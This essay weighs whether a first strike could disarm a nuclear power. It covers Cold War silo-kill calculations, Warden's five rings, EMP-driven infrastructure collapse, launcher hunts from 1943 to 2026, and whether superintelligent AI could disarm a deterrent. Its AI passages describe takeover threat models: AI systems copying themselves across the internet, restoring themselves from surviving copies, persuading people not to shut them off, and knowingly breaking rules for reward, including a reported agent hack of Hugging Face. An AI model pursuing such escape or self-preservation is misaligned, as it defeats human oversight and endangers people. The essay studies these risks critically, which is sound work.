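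Submarines create a further problem because each one that survives keeps all its missiles. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* says that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, more missiles than CBO's space interceptors could engage at once. According to the article, some experts want a defense to stop smaller attacks, including "ragged retaliation", the weakened response of a country that has already lost much of its arsenal.

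Russia and China would also adapt. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that they could easily adopt effective countermeasures. The American Physical Society warns that a missile defense protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but starts to drive an arms race immediately.

### A lead without certainty

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expresses doubt that an AI lead would bring enough certainty to justify a strike. It also argues that the Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build even by the Trump administration's optimistic estimate, which would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the project.

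The post still argues that a combined attack is plausible, because defenses would only have to "mop up" what the first strike missed. It predicts that China will remain safe, since China can use its own AI to strengthen its forces. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI and might become too weak economically to keep up, and smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time, which helps only if the country can develop AI and better defenses.

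One reader of the post pointed out that an AI system fighting for its own ends might fear retaliation less than a government does, because it could restore itself from surviving copies. The post's author agreed that an attacker with less to lose would need a smaller lead. If the attacker stood to gain as much from victory as it would lose from retaliation, any better-than-even chance of success would be enough.

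## The case that an attacker need not strike every target

Lieber, Press and Pimpale all imagine an attacker working through a list of silos, launchers and submarines. Other writers argue that the list could be much shorter, because a society depends on a few things, such as its leaders or its electricity, and stops working without them. Still others argue that an attacker might not need a list, because something able to spread or act by itself would find the remaining targets.

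### Warden's five rings

In *The Enemy as a System*, US Air Force colonel John Warden argued that planners should treat an enemy country as a system of parts that depend on one another, rather than see war as a clash of armies. He sorted the parts into five rings and compared them to a human body. According to War on the Rocks, he published the paper in 1995 as a refinement of the thinking behind the 1991 air campaign against Iraq.

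| Ring | In a country | In a body |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Government and its communications | Brain, eyes and nerves |
| Organic essentials | Electricity, oil, food and money | Food, oxygen and vital organs |
| Infrastructure | Roads, airfields and factories | Blood vessels, bones and muscles |
| Population | People | Cells |
| Fighting mechanism | Military, police and firefighters | White blood cells |

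The number of targets grows across the first four rings, from one or two top leaders to a few dozen essential facilities, many roads and factories, and a huge number of people. The armed forces form the last ring because they exist to protect the others. Warden thought an army without leaders, fuel or transport would hardly matter.

Warden expected that damage to the inner rings would persuade leaders to give in or, failing that, leave them physically unable to resist, a condition he called strategic paralysis. David Fadok, who compared Warden with another air theorist, John Boyd, describes the method as parallel strikes from the inside out, with the leaders always the main target.

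Warden estimated that a country has a few hundred vital targets with about ten points to hit at each, or several thousand points in all. Most are expensive, hard to repair and have few backups. If an attacker hits only one or two a day, the country can concentrate its repair crews and strengthen its defenses. If the attacker hits most of them at once, there is too much damage to repair and no time to adapt. Warden thought precision weapons had made this possible. More than half of the bombs the Allies aimed at German industry in the Second World War missed by well over a thousand yards, while most of those aimed at Iraqi oil and power plants in 1991 landed within a few feet of their targets.

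On this view, an attack can succeed even if many targets survive. Suppose a country has 300 vital targets and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 300 is about 2 in 100 trillion. But if the country stops working once it has lost 80 percent of them, the attack is almost certain to succeed, because the attacker needs to destroy only 240 and will destroy 270 on average. The result depends on that threshold, which Warden described only as a significant percentage.

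Scott West notes that critics questioned Warden's theory because airpower did not win the Gulf War by itself. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a "misty vision of landing a decisive blow" led the Air Force to neglect long campaigns against enemy supply lines, which have a better record. Warden himself allowed for one exception. He wrote that if an invader is so terrible that people see no hope in surrender, they may fight on as individuals, with each person becoming a separate system.

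The model also fits tanks better than it fits missile submarines. An armored division needs fuel and ammunition every day, but a submarine at sea has a reactor, food and missiles on board and could keep operating for weeks after its country's power stations failed. Paralyzing the country would protect the attacker from such a submarine only if the crew could not fire without orders from home.

### From lost power to collapse

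Electricity is the essential service that has worried American officials most. Congress set up a commission to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that comes from a nuclear explosion high above the ground and can damage electronics over a vast area. By the commission's figures, one explosion could expose about 4 million square kilometers, roughly half the area of the contiguous United States.

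The EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) argues that the failure of the electric grid could cause more harm than the failure of any other system, because all the others need power. Peter Pry, who worked on the commission's staff, later called it the "keystone" that a country needs to restore everything else.

Water pumps, food warehouses, fuel stations, telephones and banks all need electricity. The argument is that batteries and generators would keep some of them going for a while, but would then fail at about the same time. This would slow repairs to the grid, since repair crews need fuel, telephones and food too. People in cities would run out of water and food before the power came back.

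The last step assumes that repair is slower than the harm. The commission gave several reasons to expect this. Power companies keep enough crews for routine maintenance and borrow more from their neighbors after a storm, but after an EMP attack the neighbors would need their own crews. Some components are no longer made in the United States and take up to a year to arrive even in normal times. Because of automation, few people know how to run the equipment by hand.

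A shortage of crews can turn short repairs into a long outage. If each repair takes one crew two weeks, 10 crews can fix 10 failures in two weeks, but they would need 200 weeks, or almost four years, to fix 1,000.

But people can stay alive without all their usual electricity. If 5 percent of those failures cut off the waterworks and food warehouses, the 10 crews could fix these first in 10 weeks, and 100 crews could do it in two weeks. The argument for collapse therefore depends on essential supplies staying off for too long, which is a stronger claim than that the whole grid would take years to repair. The commission itself recommended planning to restore essential services first, and it thought the country could manage the danger with reasonable time and money.

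The commission's evidence was strongest for the initial damage. It tested common electronic control systems in an EMP simulator, and every system failed in some way. Some suffered physical damage, while others gave wrong readings or worked badly. The simulator did not fully reproduce a real pulse, so the commission had to use judgment to estimate the effects of an attack.

Two accidents show how dependence can help or mislead someone planning an attack. In 1991 an accidental cut to a single fiber-optic cable in the New York area blocked 60 percent of calls into and out of the city and disabled air traffic control from Washington to Boston. In 1999 a ship's radar off San Diego disrupted the wireless controls of a water authority and a gas and electric company, which then could not operate important valves remotely. They avoided a possible disaster by sending technicians to turn the valves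 by hand. A diagram of dependencies would have shown the wireless link but probably not the technicians. Sending people to thousands of sites during a national blackout would be much harder.

The commission could not calculate whether society would collapse because it found no model able to represent many systems failing at once. In one simulation, power and telephone networks took much longer to recover when each relied on the other, but the commission warned that the simulation did not represent any real network. The preface to the 2008 report calls catastrophic effects "likely" unless the country takes protective steps, while the chapter on electric power calls them "certain". The commission said it could not quantify how long an outage would have to last to cause them, but suggested a week or more across a very large region without enough outside help.

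Later official reports did not establish that an electromagnetic attack would cause collapse. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016), the GAO, Congress's audit agency, accepted that electromagnetic events could cause long outages over broad areas, a lesser outcome than collapse. The EMP Commission's *2017 Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) cited North Korea's claim that it could explode a hydrogen bomb at high altitude, but the commissioners acknowledged that they had not been able to finish all the work Congress had asked for.

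The commission worried particularly about failing states and transnational groups, which it thought the threat of retaliation might not deter. A government with cities to lose has to consider how the victim's surviving forces would respond after the power failed.

### Attackers that find their own targets

Someone has to aim a bomb, but a contagious disease or a computer worm spreads from one victim to the next without anyone choosing them. An AI system with its own goals could also search for any targets it had missed. Such growth can be very fast, since something that doubles at every step grows from one copy to more than eight billion in 33 steps.

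An attacker who lacks a complete list of targets can search repeatedly for the hidden ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 hidden assets and each sweep finds and destroys, on average, half of those that remain. After 10 sweeps, about one is left on average, and the chance that none is left is about 38 percent. After 20 sweeps, that chance is 99.9 percent. But unless the sweeps are extremely fast, this is a long campaign rather than a single blow, and the surviving assets have time to move, fire back or learn how the searcher works.

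Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that an AI attacker would not have to be cleverer than people. He thought AI systems would threaten civilization as a whole if they had roughly human skills, wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as humans. On his blog, Cold Takes, he calls AI systems' ability to copy themselves quickly crucial. A program can be copied as fast as computers become available to run it, whereas an army of people takes about twenty years to raise.

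A large population of AI systems would also be vulnerable, because it would depend on data centers, chips and electricity, and therefore on much of the same infrastructure as its victims. Blacking out a country would endanger the AI systems too, unless they had their own protected power supply. So an AI attacker would find it hard to use the commission's kind of attack and Karnofsky's at the same time.

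In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could easily spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people not to turn it off. They argue that some AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Disabling a country would be far harder than hacking a company, though, and copies on the internet cannot directly reach offline computers or farmers who have no computer.

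A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea well known in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Rendall and colleagues list among works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. The term does not specify which weapons would produce the lead, how long a takeover would last or how many people would survive it.

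Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bleaker claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Citing them, Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against assuming that an attack is impossible because nobody can describe it. But the analogy does not identify any defense that would fail, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. Gorillas have also survived, in small numbers and at our mercy, so they illustrate loss of control better than extinction.

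### Inventions without a specification

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say they think a superintelligence could speed up all military invention, and they distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its rivals without removing their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new kinds of EMP device and better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear threat, leaving rivals at the winner's mercy.

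The distinction supports a limited version of Warden's argument. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an attacker could wreck a country's infrastructure and still face its nuclear weapons. As ways to get from dominance to monopoly, they mention sensors that expose submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher and defenses that stop retaliation. An attacker would still need a target list, which the sensors and AI would compile, while the defenses would stop retaliation from any weapons it missed, much as Pimpale proposes. Only their last category, "unknown unknowns", might remove the need for a list, though by definition nobody can say how.

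Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That conquest shows that a small force can overthrow a large state, but it was not a single blow. It took about two years, and the Spanish had many thousands of local allies and the help of smallpox.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that a superintelligence must meet to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It must improve military power very suddenly, because rivals could match or interfere with gradual progress, and it must undermine nuclear retaliation. The paper does not claim that either will happen. It argues that anyone who believes in such an advantage should expect rivals to attack the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage such a project.

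Experts disagree about whether AI could ever meet these conditions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three views. One group thinks the first country to build a superintelligence could easily neutralize its opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher in this group, thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. A second group expects AI to become similarly powerful but thinks humans would lose control of it. A third thinks AI will transform work without producing weapons that let one country defeat all others. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the claims about nuclear weapons because he thinks countries could defeat such attacks with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

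### The questions in dispute

Five questions of fact divide writers who expect something to survive, writers who think hiding places are disappearing, and writers who think an attacker can ignore most targets.

| Question | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker find the forces? | Winter-Levy and Lalwani think some submarines or launchers would escape. Lieber and Press think better sensors make this less certain, especially for small arsenals. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might find them all. |
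| Does command survive? | Warden thought leaders and their communications were the best targets. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deep bunkers and separate networks would protect them, but worry about cyberattack. |
| Do networks and economies recover? | The EMP Commission feared that repair would be too slow to keep people alive. Others expect scattered people and skills to be enough to rebuild, though perhaps not quickly. |
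| Do the conquered resist? | Warden expected most governments to give in once they lost their essentials. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and the Taliban, which fought on for years. |
| Can contagion reach everyone? | Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to leave nobody alive. Skeptics expect distance and isolation to protect some people from anything that spreads. |

The attacker's aim determines which answers matter. An attacker who only wants to escape retaliation can ignore the economy, but one who wants to rule the country afterwards may need its power stations and railways intact.

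## Could a first strike have destroyed silos and bomber bases? Cold War assessments

Silos and bomber bases do not move, so an attacker usually knows where they are. American analysts spent much of the Cold War trying to calculate whether an attacker could destroy them all, which depended on the accuracy and timing of the strike and the strength of the concrete.

### Bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s, before either superpower had long-range missiles, Wohlstetter led a RAND study of where the US Air Force should base its bombers. The Air Force planned to station many of them overseas, within easy reach of their targets. Wohlstetter's team pointed out that Soviet bombers could easily reach these bases too, and recommended keeping the force in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling. The team judged each option by how many bombers could still reach their targets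 after a surprise attack.

Wohlstetter later complained that people still confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. He pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, might destroy many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground.

### Kaysen's plan for 55 bombers

By 1961 the same weakness was more serious on the Soviet side. Moscow was threatening Western access to Berlin, but most of its long-range nuclear force consisted of bombers on unprotected airfields. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for Bundy at the White House, thought the American war plan was far too destructive to use in a fight over Berlin. The alert force alone was expected to kill 37 percent of the Soviet population, and the full force 54 percent. His *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) sketched a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that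 could reach the United States.

Kaysen counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases where they would stop on the way, and 16 points at missile sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points to hit first. About a third of these, or 21, lay close enough to another aim point for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. He assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would fail to arrive, which raised the number needed to 55. The bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many different places, and drop their first and last bombs no more than 15 minutes apart. He thought the raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000.

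Kaysen claimed only a "fair probability" of substantial success. The Soviet Union might have more missile sites than he had counted, some of its bombers might be at other bases or already in the air, and its missile submarines might be at sea. He called his allowance for lost aircraft "quite arbitrary". If the Soviet Union could still deliver even a few megatons to American cities, 5 to 13 million people might die.

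The official war plan gives a rough idea of how likely Kaysen's raid was to succeed. The plan assigned several kinds of weapon to each important target, yet the average chance of at least one weapon exploding at each aim point was only 87 percent. At that rate, the raid would have missed about eight of its 62 aim points and had about a 1 in 5,600 chance of hitting them all. Surprise might have improved the odds, but even a 99 percent chance at each point gives only a 54 percent chance of hitting them all.

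Kaysen wanted later raids to hit whatever the first one missed, but the first raid would have alerted the Soviet crews. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Kennedy that the Soviets could launch fueled missiles within 5 to 10 minutes if the crews were on alert, or within three hours from routine standby. The plan therefore depended on Soviet forces being at low readiness during a crisis.

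Kennedy received a summary of the plan and asked whether a limited first strike was feasible. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), Lemnitzer defended the existing war plan and tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative. The number of targets was also in dispute. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, told Kennedy he doubted the intelligence estimate of about 20 Soviet launch pads for long-range missiles.

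The opportunity for a successful first strike did not last. Even Lieber and Press, who think nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable again, accept that the superpowers were in a real stalemate during the later decades of the Cold War.

### Calculating the loss of a silo

As both countries moved their missiles into hardened silos, accuracy became the main issue. Analysts measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the average point of impact within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which an explosion destroys the silo. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) put the lethal radius at roughly 300 meters for a half-megaton warhead and an American silo able to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch.

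If misses scatter at random around the silo, the chance that one working warhead destroys it, known as the single-shot kill probability, is

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is 50 percent. When it is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the chance rises to 94 percent.

Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos. The lethal radius is 250 meters, and 85 percent of the warheads work.

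| CEP | Chance that a working warhead destroys the silo | Chance after allowing for reliability | Silos that survive two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 50% | 42.5% | 66 |
| 120 m | 95% | 81% | 7 |
| 0 m | 100% | 85% | 4 or 5 |

With a CEP of 250 meters, a silo has a 57.5 percent chance of surviving each warhead and a 33 percent chance of surviving both, so about 66 of the 200 survive. With a CEP of 120 meters, about seven survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 1,800. Perfect accuracy would still leave four or five, because both warheads would malfunction at about 2 percent of the silos.

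Lieber and Press estimate that an American submarine warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. Two such warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 standing in 1985, but only two in 2017. By the formula, the lethal radius must have grown about fivefold relative to the CEP. Press estimates that typical miss distances halved twice, which would account for most of that change. Even at the 2017 figure, two warheads per silo would have about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200.

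### The window of vulnerability

In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. One missile could now destroy several others in their silos, which seemed to give an advantage to whichever side fired first. By the late 1970s, American analysts often assumed that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles could destroy about 90 percent of the American ones. The largest Soviet missiles carried up to ten warheads, so 210 of them could aim about two warheads at each American silo.

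In October 1977 the Soviets began testing versions with better guidance, and American intelligence estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 meters. Bunn and Tsipis show how such figures produced alarming results. With a CEP of 250 meters and perfect reliability, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, and two have an 86 percent chance. If only 75 percent of the warheads work, two have a 72 percent chance. A 1981 intelligence estimate put the chance at 75 to 80 percent, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

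Those who warned of a "window of vulnerability" knew that American submarines and bombers would survive. They worried about losing the land-based missiles, which they thought were the only weapons that could attack Soviet silos. Without them, a president could still retaliate against Soviet cities, but he might not, because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. A Soviet leader who struck first would have had to risk his country's destruction on the chance that the president would hold back. American intelligence calculated in 1980 that US forces other than the land-based missiles could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy, measured by value.

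*Soviet Vulnerabilities*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that former secretary of state Henry Kissinger foresaw five to seven dangerous years. It called the thesis exclusively Western and found no Soviet authority who supported it.

In January 1983 President Reagan asked a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to decide what to do about America's land-based missiles. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) concluded that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of their missile force. Yet it recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, according to Reagan's April address, reprinted by the State Department.

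The commissioners wanted weapons that could threaten Soviet silos and bunkers, and they thought a full triad made an attack harder to plan. They considered a fully disarming attack virtually impossible, even though they thought most of the silos could be lost.

Their choice still made each silo a more tempting target, because each MX carried ten warheads. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 77 of the 100 missiles, or 770 American warheads, even if several things went wrong for the attacker. The commission itself had said that both countries should reduce the value of individual targets.

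### What Soviet records show

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers became available at Stanford University after the Cold War. Soviet planners had put the CEP of the improved missiles at 350 to 400 meters, well above the American figure. The Soviet Union did build missiles with a CEP of about 220 meters, but it decided to develop them only in 1983 and deployed them late in the decade.

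Putting the Soviet figures into Bunn and Tsipis's calculation changes the result considerably.

| Estimate for two warheads per silo | Minuteman silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Bunn and Tsipis, CEP 250 m, perfect reliability | 86% |
| American intelligence, 1981 | 75–80% |
| Bunn and Tsipis, CEP 250 m, 75% reliability | 72% |
| Same, with CEP 350 m | 51% |
| Same, with CEP 400 m | 43% |

Podvig used somewhat different assumptions about reliability and hardness and found that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

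The earlier American estimates overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. In 1974 American intelligence thought the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads had a CEP, the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land, of about 470 meters. Team B, a panel formed in 1976 to challenge the official analysts, argued that the missiles were more accurate than that, and later official estimates moved to about 400 meters. Soviet records give 650 to 700 meters, so the revision increased the error.

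American intelligence also overestimated how well Soviet silos were protected. In 1978 it estimated that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet missiles in silos could survive an American first strike, while Podvig estimates about 300. In 1979 some 41 percent of the silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. Both errors made the balance look worse for the United States than it was. The Soviet Union kept far more of its nuclear strength in silos than the United States did, so it had more reason to fear a first strike on them.

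Soviet missiles might have been less accurate in wartime than in tests, because most test flights covered about 6,300 kilometers and a missile would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 to reach the American silos. Podvig relies heavily on one official's collection, though the collection includes copies of government documents and is consistent with what retired Soviet officers told interviewers in the 1990s.

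Soviet commanders made a similar mistake about American intentions. Satellite photographs showed American silos close together, near their control centers, with little overhead protection. The commanders concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

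### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each warhead's error is independent of the others, but some errors affect many warheads at once. If the attacker's map places a missile field 20 meters too far south, every warhead aimed at that field will tend to land too far south by the same distance. Mistakes about gravity along the route or wind over the target have a similar effect.

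Bunn and Tsipis compare independent errors to two thousand rolls of the dice, which will almost certainly average out, and a shared error to a single roll. In their calculation, a shared error of less than about 100 meters hardly matters, but one of about 280 meters would reduce the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 50 percent. The attacker would discover such a common-cause failure only during the attack.

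Peacetime tests cannot rule out larger errors in wartime. A missile's instruments cannot sense gravity directly, so its guidance computer relies on a model of the Earth's gravity along the planned route. In a war, missiles would fly over different terrain from the test range, and often much farther. American test warheads come down at Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest weather in the world. If the wartime CEP (the radius within which half the warheads land) were 10 percent larger than the tests suggested, the share of silos destroyed would fall from 72 to 66 percent. The hardness of the silos was even more difficult to check, since nobody had ever exposed one to a nuclear explosion.

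Warheads can also destroy or deflect one another, which planners call fratricide. If two arrive at the same silo together, radiation from the first explosion destroys the other. If one arrives seconds later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and tons of debris. At six kilometers per second, a collision with a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy the warhead. Large particles can take 20 minutes to fall back to the ground.

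An attacker could wait ten minutes between the two waves. On mild assumptions about the remaining dust, fratricide would then reduce the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 65 percent. But the delay gives the defender time to fire. A missile leaving its silo moves slowly enough to pass through the dust safely, and a quarter of the silos would be unharmed because the first warhead aimed at them had failed. If the defender launched those missiles, the attacker would destroy only 56 percent of the force. The attacker might try to trap the missiles in their silos by setting off more warheads overhead at regular intervals, a tactic called pindown.

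Bunn and Tsipis calculated that two waves would destroy 45 percent of the silos if the weapons also proved less accurate, reliable and powerful than expected and the silos proved harder. With a large shared error, the figure would fall to 31 percent. Without that error, a third wave would raise the total from 45 to 57 percent, but it would use another 1,000 Soviet warheads to destroy about 250 American ones. They ultimately estimated that an attack would probably destroy 50 to 90 percent of the silos.

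These cases are deliberately pessimistic for the attacker, who could also have better luck than average. Podvig warns that simple models tend, if anything, to understate what an attacker could do, citing *Strategic Vulnerability*, a 1976 paper by John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin.

Better accuracy also makes some of the uncertainties less important. With a CEP of 250 meters and a lethal radius of 300 meters, a 10 percent loss of accuracy cuts a working warhead's chance of success from 63 to 56 percent. With a CEP of 125 meters, the same loss cuts it only from 98 to 96 percent. Bunn and Tsipis expected that halving the Soviet CEP would let an attack destroy more than 80 percent of the silos even under unfavorable conditions. Their reassuring conclusion therefore applied to the missiles of 1983 and is much weaker for modern ones.

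### Hitting bombers and silos together

Timing protected the United States more than the concrete in its silos did. Part of its bomber force could take off within 15 minutes. Only missiles from nearby submarines could arrive sooner, and Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Soviet land-based missiles were accurate enough to threaten the silos but took about 30 minutes to arrive, which gave those bombers time to take off.

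If the Soviets fired their land-based and submarine missiles at the same time, nuclear explosions at the bomber bases would give the United States at least 15 minutes to launch its own land-based missiles. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, American sensors would detect the land-based missiles almost half an hour in advance, and the alert bombers would be in the air before the missiles landed. Bunn and Tsipis expected this protection to weaken once submarine missiles became accurate enough to destroy silos.

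Even a well-timed attack on the silos would have involved more than 2,000 explosions near the ground and caused an estimated 20 to 40 million civilian casualties. An attacker could hardly have expected the United States to treat that as a limited strike and keep its submarines out of the war.

### Launching before the warheads land

A country that launches under attack fires its missiles while the enemy's are still on their way or have just begun to land, so most of the incoming warheads hit empty silos. The accuracy of the warheads and the hardness of the silos then matter much less than sensors, communications and a quick decision. The United States had renounced this policy by 1983 because a mistake would be catastrophic, but a Soviet planner could not be sure that a president would keep to that decision with hundreds of missiles approaching.

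The Soviet Union had less time. According to Podvig, its location made it impossible to launch before the first warheads landed, so it prepared to fire while nearby silos were under attack. Soviet engineers designed several missiles to launch within about three minutes of an attack on their silo. The government also built warning radars and satellites, and the satellites entered full service in 1982. In September 1983 they set off an alarm for an American missile attack, which Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged to be false.

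Kaysen had seen the danger of false alarms in 1961, when the main weapons were still bombers. Commanders could recall a bomber, unlike a missile, but it might have flown for six hours by then and would need about eight hours on the ground before it could leave again. He feared that the Soviets could exploit this gap by faking an attack, and that American leaders, knowing about the gap, would refuse to believe that an alarm was false.

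A crisis makes this worse. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, only about 1 percent of alarms are real. If leaders in a crisis think the daily chance is one in 100, they should conclude that an alarm from the same sensors is about 91 percent likely to be real. Leaders who have already misread the other side's intentions, as both governments did, will therefore also misread an alarm.

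More accurate missiles give a country a better chance of destroying its opponent's silos, which can give the opponent a reason to launch its own missiles sooner and on weaker evidence. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* described fears that the Soviet Union would respond to the MX by adopting a policy of launching on warning.

### Agreement and distortion

Almost everyone in these debates agreed that fixed targets were becoming easier to destroy, but they disagreed about how quickly and about what an attacker would gain. The commission thought almost all the silos could be lost, and Bunn and Tsipis thought perhaps half would survive, but none of them believed that a Soviet strike could disarm the United States, since submarines at sea and some bombers would escape. The disarming strike that came closest to being feasible was Kaysen's, against a small and mostly unprotected Soviet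 force, and he would not promise that it would work.

Analysts had to fill gaps in their information with assumptions, which distorted their estimates. A cautious defender assumes that the enemy has accurate missiles and strong silos, while a cautious attacker assumes that its own missiles are inaccurate. Bunn and Tsipis complained that Congress and the public usually saw only the defender's version. They also had a cause to promote, since they used their results to argue for limits on missile testing. The Scowcroft Commission hoped to build a national consensus around a new missile, which is easier to justify if the existing ones are in danger. Military planners in 1961 calculated Soviet deaths in detail but, as Kaysen noted, customarily left American and allied deaths out of their presentations.

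The Soviet government planned to harden all its silos to 1,500 pounds per square inch but apparently never did so. Instead, it put much of its effort into mobile missiles, and by 1990 it had 288 Topol missiles on trucks and 33 larger missiles on trains.

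## Can mobile and hidden forces on land be found and destroyed?

Putting missiles on trucks and trains, as the Soviet Union did, forces an attacker to find them before aiming at them. Nobody has ever tried to destroy a nuclear power's mobile launchers, so the best evidence comes from four air campaigns against conventional forces: the Allied attacks on German V-weapons in 1943–45, the hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991, NATO's attacks on Yugoslav armor in 1999, and the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026.

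To hunt a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect an object, identify it as a real launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, strike it and confirm the result. If any of the first four steps fails, the launcher survives. If the attacker cannot confirm the result, they do not know whether to strike again.

### V-weapon sites, 1943–45

To bombard Britain, Germany built the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying explosives, and the V-2, a ballistic missile. In late 1943 Allied photographs revealed nearly a hundred V-1 launch sites in northern France. Between December and the following June, Allied bombers flew about 25,000 sorties against V-weapon targets and dropped about 36,000 tons of bombs.

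Allied analysts judged, largely correctly, that the bombing had put most of the V-1 launch sites out of action, but the Germans had already given up on those sites. They kept up some repairs to attract more bombs and meanwhile built simpler sites from prefabricated parts, which were much harder to see from the air. The V-1 attack on London began on June 13, 1944, and Germany launched roughly 10,000 V-1s at Britain in all. The bombing probably delayed the attack by some months, though estimates vary.

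A V-2 crew could fire from firm ground in a wood or from a city street, without a prepared site, and then drive away. Germany fired more than 3,000 of the missiles, and the launches ended only in late March 1945, when Allied armies were closing in on the firing areas.

### The Scud hunt, 1991

Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles during the 43-day Gulf War. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official American study, the coalition made roughly 1,500 strikes on Scud-related targets. Only about 15 percent of these were against mobile launchers, and the rest hit factories, fixed sites and suspected hiding places.

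Aircrews claimed, without confirmation, to have destroyed about eighty launchers, and special forces claimed about twenty more. According to the survey, crews already in the air saw signs of a launch on 42 occasions, but on only eight of them (19 percent) could they pick out the launcher well enough to drop a bomb. Iraqi crews had cut their preparation time, avoided radio transmissions that could reveal them before a launch, and scattered decoys around the launch areas.

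### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army out of Kosovo and flew about 10,000 strike sorties against all kinds of targets. Each check of the number of pieces of equipment destroyed produced a lower count.

| Count | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| American officials, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | up to 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
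| Wrecks found by US Air Force investigators, as *Newsweek* reported in 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO answered that the Yugoslav army had time to tow away its wrecks, and that NATO's figures also drew on cockpit video and other intelligence. The true numbers may therefore lie between the last two rows. Pilots usually stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and from that height a wooden tank can look much like a real one. Even the highest count was only about a third of the tanks NATO thought were in Kosovo.

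### Iran, 2026

Iran had spent decades building tunnels for its missiles and launchers. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, and made the missile force one of their main targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and the Israeli Air Force another 750, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, told Congress that they had carried out more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days of major combat. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that replacing the munitions used up to August 1 would cost $21.7 billion.

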